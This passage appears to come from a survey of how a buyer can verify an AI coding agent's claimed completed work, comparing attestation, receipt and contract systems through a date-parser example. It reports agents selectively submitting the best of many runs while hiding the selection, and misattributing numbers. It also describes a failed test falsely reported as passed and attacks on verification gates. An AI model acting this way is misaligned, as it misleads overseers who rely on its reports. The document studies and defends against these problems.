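After all seven steps, the buyer still depends on the contract, because a parser that fails only on leap days the contract doesn't list would pass every step. A buyer who cannot rerun the tests also depends on the assumptions in steps 3 to 5.

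### What existing systems cover

The next table compares eight systems against the eight requirements, based on each system's own documents. "Bound to" gives what the evidence identifies. *TRACE* (2026), for example, identifies an agent's run but not the task or its result. "Partly" means the system meets only part of the requirement, or meets it only if the user adds something, such as a signer's key from another source.

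| System | Portable | Authentic | Bound to | Fresh | Replayable | Complete | Confidential | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVS | Yes | Partly | A session | No | No | Partly | Partly | Nothing |
| in-toto test result | Yes | Yes | A commit and its tests | No | Partly | No | Partly | Nothing |
| SCITT receipt profile (Toraman) | Yes | Yes | One action | Partly | No | Partly | Not assessed | Nothing |
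| Sello (Figuera) | Yes | Yes | One call | Partly | No | No | Yes | Nothing |
| *TRACE* | Yes | Yes | One run | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Rules on tool calls |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Yes | Partly | One run | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Promotion to production |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination (Liu) | Partly | No | A task and its answers | Partly | Recalculates values | Partly | No | When the agent may stop |
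| Proof-or-Stop (Huang and colleagues) | Partly | With a local key | The tracked source files | Yes | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Each stage of the job |

The most portable records usually don't establish whether the work is finished, so someone else has to decide. Evidence-Carrying Termination and Proof-or-Stop do decide this, but they have no outside signer. No system fully meets the completeness requirement.

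For the parser, the nearest combination would start with an in-toto test result that has extra fields for the time and the random number. The test service would sign it and register it as in Sello, and a gate using the buyer's own keys and rules would check it. Someone would still have to write the software that joins these parts.

### The September 2026 survey

Koch looked for a single system that joins the parts. The survey, which closed on 23 September 2026, covered ten coding-agent and development platforms and six products for code quality and governance, along with standards, policy tools and research. It found no system whose public documents set out all nine of these properties in one contract:

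1. The properties that each claim requires.
2. A profile of what each source of evidence can establish.
3. Binding to the exact artifact and policy.
4. A rule that a failure counts even when other evidence is a pass.
5. Independence and authority that match the risk.
6. Explicit rules for exceptions.
7. New checks when something the evidence depends on has changed.
8. A list of the models, software and tools that influenced the work.
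9. A final check, in one indivisible step, just before the action.

The finding has limits. Koch calls the survey a bounded scan, not a systematic review, and private products may do more than their public documents describe. The nine properties are also those of Koch's own design, the Assurance Spine, so it is not surprising that no other system has exactly this set.

The list also leaves out much of what the parser's buyer needs, including the ability to rerun a check, hide confidential data and take the evidence to another machine. A system could have all nine properties and still leave the buyer dependent on the operator's host. The Assurance Spine is also incomplete as software, because its full admission rules are in one repository and the code that runs agents is in another.

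### Three later systems

In October 2026, after the survey closed, researchers published three systems that join more of the chain.

Ciliberto and colleagues come closest to a complete proof with Proof-Carrying Contracts. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation to check which version of the Airlock, the proof-checking program, is running. Anyone may host it, because the parties check the software rather than the host. The agent works inside the Airlock and can reach the outside only through the contract's tools. If the agent has not proved the goal by the deadline, the Airlock refunds the client's payment.

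The researchers know of no other approach that combines an enforcement mechanism both parties can check, guarantees that hold even for a hijacked agent, and payment on proof. For the parser, the goal could be that the test tool has recorded a pass for every test in T on the delivered commit. A false pass from a faulty test tool would still release the payment. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

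*Actions with Receipts* binds a claim to its source, its run and a repeatable check. Its system caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When the researchers removed any one binding, detection of the matching attack fell to between 2% and 6%. But the system trusts the software that runs the agent and writes the log, so a dishonest operator can still supply a false record.

A valid receipt also does not show that the source supports the claim. A simple word-matching rule accepted all 16 passages that shared words with a claim without supporting it. A stricter rule wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate test, and 9.4% when the kinds of error were new.

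*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) combines a promise, a record and a payout. The company that provides an agent deposits money to back a promise that the agent will follow a rule, such as "send email only to people on this list". After every recorded action, the recording software sends the user a signed checkpoint, so the provider cannot later shorten the log unnoticed. If the user reports a violation, the provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. A missing or altered log counts against the provider.

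In tests on three benchmarks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and similar facts as structured data. The false-positive rates were 6.7% and 7.4%.

The parser's buyer could use this to enforce a promise that the agent will not delete tests. It would not show that the parser works, because it covers forbidden actions and not unfinished work. Hua and colleagues also assume that the provider installs the recording software faithfully. Their rule about missing logs is still worth copying into a completion contract because it removes the benefit of withholding evidence.

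### A verdict that rests on local keys and rules

Suppose the operator's gate accepts the parser under rules that allow two skipped tests. The gate signs "accepted" with a key on the operator's host, and the operator sends the buyer only this verdict. The signature is valid, but the buyer's contract allows no skipped tests. Proof-or-Stop's verdicts have the same weakness once they leave the host.

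Sealing the verdict does not correct it if it was already wrong. *rer-artifact* (2026), another proposed record format, offers integrity without requiring trust in the operator, but only after sealing.

NovaFabric at least makes the weakness visible. Its verifier reports whether a record is intact and, separately, how well the signer's identity is established, on a scale that starts at "self-asserted". Each exported bundle includes its own signing key, so the verifier warns buyers unless they supply the key they expect. In strict mode, a run record fails the check if any of its trust claims has no outside anchor.

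The buyer's best option is to ignore the operator's verdict and compute a new one from the evidence, using the buyer's own rules and keys. Researchers could test such a verifier by giving an attacker the operator's key, policy file and host, and asking the attacker to build the most convincing bundle possible for a broken commit. The verifier passes if it never returns "accepted" for that commit.

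### A proof that outlasts what it describes

After the buyer merges the parser, another company's agent might copy it, change one line and pass the new commit on with the old proof. Comparing digests would reveal the change, but not later events outside the commit, such as the discovery of a bug in the test program or the theft of the service's key. A file that anyone can check offline cannot contain information about events after its signing, so the buyer can't have both full portability and full freshness.

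Koch sorts the dependencies that can invalidate evidence into nine categories, from source code to hardware and human authority. One of his examples is a temperature sensor in an electronic product. If a new version of the circuit board moves a signal to another pin, the tests of the software's pin settings are out of date, but the approval of the original requirement may still stand.

The verifier can see what to check from a list of these dependencies, but needs a network connection to find out whether any have changed. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone examine the proof offline and to require an online check of keys, rules and dependencies just before a merge or payment.

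A good test would change one dependency at a time after the service signs the result, covering all nine categories. The verifier should cancel exactly the claims that depended on the changed item. A verifier that cancels every claim is safe but causes unnecessary reruns, so the test should count those too.

### When replay needs private data

Suppose the bug appears only in a file of customers' birth dates, which the operator isn't allowed to show the buyer. The buyer then can't rerun the most important test. If the operator replaces the real dates with invented ones, the buyer can rerun a test, but it may no longer trigger the bug.

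NovaFabric has the same conflict. It stores the full text of model requests and responses at every recording level, because one of its replay modes needs the recorded responses. Before sealing the record, it searches for secrets using known patterns, but this can miss passwords and personal data.

A proof or an attested machine can check data without revealing it, but someone has to prevent the operator from choosing convenient data. *ZK-SR117* (2026) examines this problem for a bank that wants to prove to a regulator that its lending is fair without showing customers' records. The regulator sends a random number that determines which records the proof must cover. However, the bank could remove unfavorable records before the number arrives, and the proof would still be valid. The suggested fix is for the bank to publish a cryptographic commitment to the whole data set earlier, on a fixed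 schedule.

For the parser, the operator would put a salted digest of the customer file in the contract before any fix existed. An attested test service would later check the file against that digest, run the tests and release only the number of failures. The buyer could no longer rerun the tests independently and would again have to trust the service and the chip.

To show that it has solved the conflict, a system would have to pass two tests with the same evidence. It should reject a run if the operator has removed a few difficult dates from the file, and an attacker who has the whole proof should be unable to tell whether a particular customer's birth date is in it.

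### One passing run out of ten

An agent might test its work ten times, get nine failures and one pass, and sign only the pass. Every signature and digest in the delivery would still be valid.

Whether this is misleading depends on the claim. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) distinguishes picking a good artifact, for which a few attempts are enough if someone first checks that each followed the rules, from ranking agents, which takes tens of runs. If the agent wrote ten parsers and only the tenth is correct, the buyer can accept the tenth after a thorough check and ignore the others. But the operator can't use that pass to claim that the agent reliably fixes such bugs.

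The problem is worse for measurements. Suppose the contract requires the new parser to be 5% faster, it is in fact no faster, and random variation produces a 5% gain in one timing out of ten. If the operator makes ten independent timings and reports the best, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Agents do report selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed that they knew about it. Removing selection that went beyond the task's rules eliminated most of the improvement.

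Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numerical claims from agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. So when the parser finds "225 passed" in a signed log, the verifier must also establish which run that result came from.

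Disclosure would help, but many developers omit it. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of 24 such systems, found that developers disclosed the number of attempts and how they chose among them for 67% of the systems, but released random seeds or run traces for only 38%.

A known remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices that such a plan should fix, including the number of runs per condition. *EvoX* (2026) adds versioned rules that decide which attempt represents the result, and it keeps excluded attempts traceable. Under its rule for exclusions, a verified fault in the test setup may invalidate a run, but a failure by the agent still counts.

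The parser's contract could do the same by fixing the number of official runs, having the test service number and register each one, and stating which run counts. It cannot prevent private rehearsals, but it can make them less useful. After the operator has submitted commit D, the buyer's random number could select 100 new test dates, which an ordinary calendar program can judge. A parser that mishandles 2% of the possible dates would escape all 100 with probability

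0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%,

and 200 dates would cut this to 2%. The operator could not have rehearsed with these particular dates.

To test the whole system, researchers could have an operator make ten official attempts, fail the first nine and present only the successful tenth. If the operator claims that the agent is reliable, the verifier should return "one success in ten", or "undetermined" if it cannot find the other attempts, and it fails the test if it returns "passed".

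### Outside records with no shared format

When an agent pays the €400 invoice, the approval may be in the buyer's accounting system, the request in the agent's log and the transfer in the bank's ledger. These systems may use different reference numbers, and one may record the amount as 400.00 euros and another as 40,000 cents. Msebenzi points out that evidence of what an agent did is split among operators' logs, platforms' records and payment receipts.

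Toraman published two companion drafts on this problem on 14 August 2026. One defines an action digest, a value that anyone can compute from an approval and the exact attempt to carry it out, using a public rule. Parties with different record formats can include this value in their records to show that they mean the same action. The other covers payments and lets a relying party check the effect against a public ledger. An ordinary bank account is not on a public ledger, so the parser's buyer would still need the bank to supply a signed record that includes the digest.

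If the outside party has not included a shared digest, someone has to match the records. *Disclosure Evidence* (Dogru, 2026) compares a gateway's receipts for access to data with a separate account from the data source. It classifies each item as matched, observed without a receipt, listed in a receipt but not observed, excluded, or undecided, which keeps uncertain cases visible. However, the operator declares which items correspond, so a dishonest operator might match two payments to one approval.

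A convincing test would use three organizations that have not agreed on a format. They would process 1,000 payments, some duplicated, split, refunded or refused. The verifier would have to match the records without the operator's help and report the cases it could not settle.

### Trusting whoever wrote the contract

The buyer in the running case wrote the contract, but an insurer or another company that later relies on the proof did not. Suppose the operator had offered the buyer a ready-made contract with only one test date, 29 February 2024. A parser that wrongly accepts 29 February in every year would satisfy that contract, and the proof would still be valid.

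*SoK* (2026), a review of systems for trade between agents, makes the same point about cryptographic proofs. A proof that a computation ran shows that the task was done only if it covers the acceptance condition the parties agreed on. Ciliberto and his co-authors concede that enforcing a badly written agreement cannot repair it. They suggest reusing reviewed templates and recording who is responsible for each remaining assumption. Someone who later reads the parser's contract could then see who chose the dates and who reviewed them, but would still have to judge whether the choice was good.

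Testing the contract itself gives better evidence, and *AgentProofBench* (2026) does this for tasks on websites. A program receives the task and can inspect the site before and after the agent's work, then returns "pass", "fail" or "unknown". The researchers freeze the program and test it from different starting states, so it can't succeed by memorizing the answer for one of them.

People who have not seen the parser's contract could test it in a similar way by writing 50 faulty parsers and 50 correct ones. The contract should reject every faulty parser and accept every correct one. If the 50 faulty parsers are a random sample of likely faults, a contract that catches them all could still miss up to 6% of such faults, at 95% confidence. The sample would also not include faults that nobody thought of.

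### Work split among several agents

Suppose the operator's agent hires one agent to fix the parser and another to update the booking form that uses it. Each part comes with a valid proof that the agent met its own contract, but the combined program is wrong. The new parser returns an empty value for a date that does not exist, while the form checks for an error message, so customers can book a room for 29 February 2027.

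*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that verification and liability pass back up the delegation chain. If A hires B and B hires C, B has to check C's work and remains responsible for it. This settles who is responsible for the booking form, but B still needs a way to find the fault.

The missing piece is a check on the combination. Sun and colleagues give each claim a set of checks that together are meant to imply it. For delegated work, the rule would be

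c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ ∧ g ⇒ c,

where c₁ to cₖ are the subcontractors' claims, g is the check on the assembled result and c is the claim to the buyer. Here g would be a test that enters 29 February 2027 into the form. Without g, all the subcontractors' claims can be true while c is false.

The buyer may also want to know who did each part. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent signs a message containing its result, the remaining work and a hash of the previous message. These messages record how the task was divided. In one setting, an agent checks only the previous agent's signature, so it relies on that agent to have checked the earlier steps.

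A subcontractor's signature alone does not prove who hired it. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) show that with an ordinary hash chain, a thief who steals a subcontractor's key can sign a record naming any company as the one that assigned the work. They therefore require both companies to sign each handover. In a live test on one computer, all 30 properly delegated tasks passed verification, and the verifier rejected a claim signed only with the subcontractor's key. The evidence added about 42 milliseconds to a 771-millisecond task.

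This method fails if the thief has both keys, and it relies on a trusted registry of companies. The later systems described above also have trouble with delegation. Proof-Carrying Contracts so far covers only a single agent, and the insurance system does not cover work passed to agents without its recording software.

A test for delegated work could include three deliveries: one whose two parts are each sound but do not fit together, one with a forged handover, and one involving a subcontractor that secretly hires someone else. The verifier should refuse all three. It should also identify the failed combination in the first and the missing signature in the second.

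### Attacking the whole chain

Researchers have tested many of these parts separately. Hu's team swapped pieces of evidence, Liu and Yu forged handovers, and Huang's team tampered with receipts. An attacker will look for weaknesses in how the parts fit together, such as a genuine hardware report for a program whose tests are too weak.

Koch has proposed a broader benchmark but has not run it. It would test seven gates of increasing strictness on the same cases. The weakest accepts the agent's word that the task is done. The next five require, in turn, that an evidence file exists, that it has the right format, that someone signed it, that a policy check passed, and that a review exists. The strictest applies all the rules of the Assurance Spine. The results would show how much each common shortcut misses.

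Koch lists twelve kinds of case, including evidence for the wrong artifact, a reused approval and a change between approval and action. For the parser's buyer, the list should also include withheld runs, a log that shows different readers different histories, weak tests and forged handovers. Pairs of faults matter too, because one fault can hide another, and Koch's twelve kinds alone give 66 pairs.

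Some cases should have no attacker. *Hearsay* examined 395 unaltered records from agents' own software and found that 33 would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from one program, SWE-agent, which often left out some of the tool calls an agent made in parallel. In another experiment, a small program reported a failed test as passed to both the model and its log. Checking against a separate record of the system's activity caught the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. The agent's log alone would have given a verifier no grounds to reject the result.

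The benchmark also needs correct deliveries because, as Zhao and colleagues note, rejecting every request would be safe but useless. Koch's measures therefore include false refusals, reviewers' time and the cost of storing evidence, as well as bad work that gets through.

Bhardwaj et al. found that gates repaired against known faults can still accept new ones. An outside team should therefore write the attacks after the developers have frozen the verifier.
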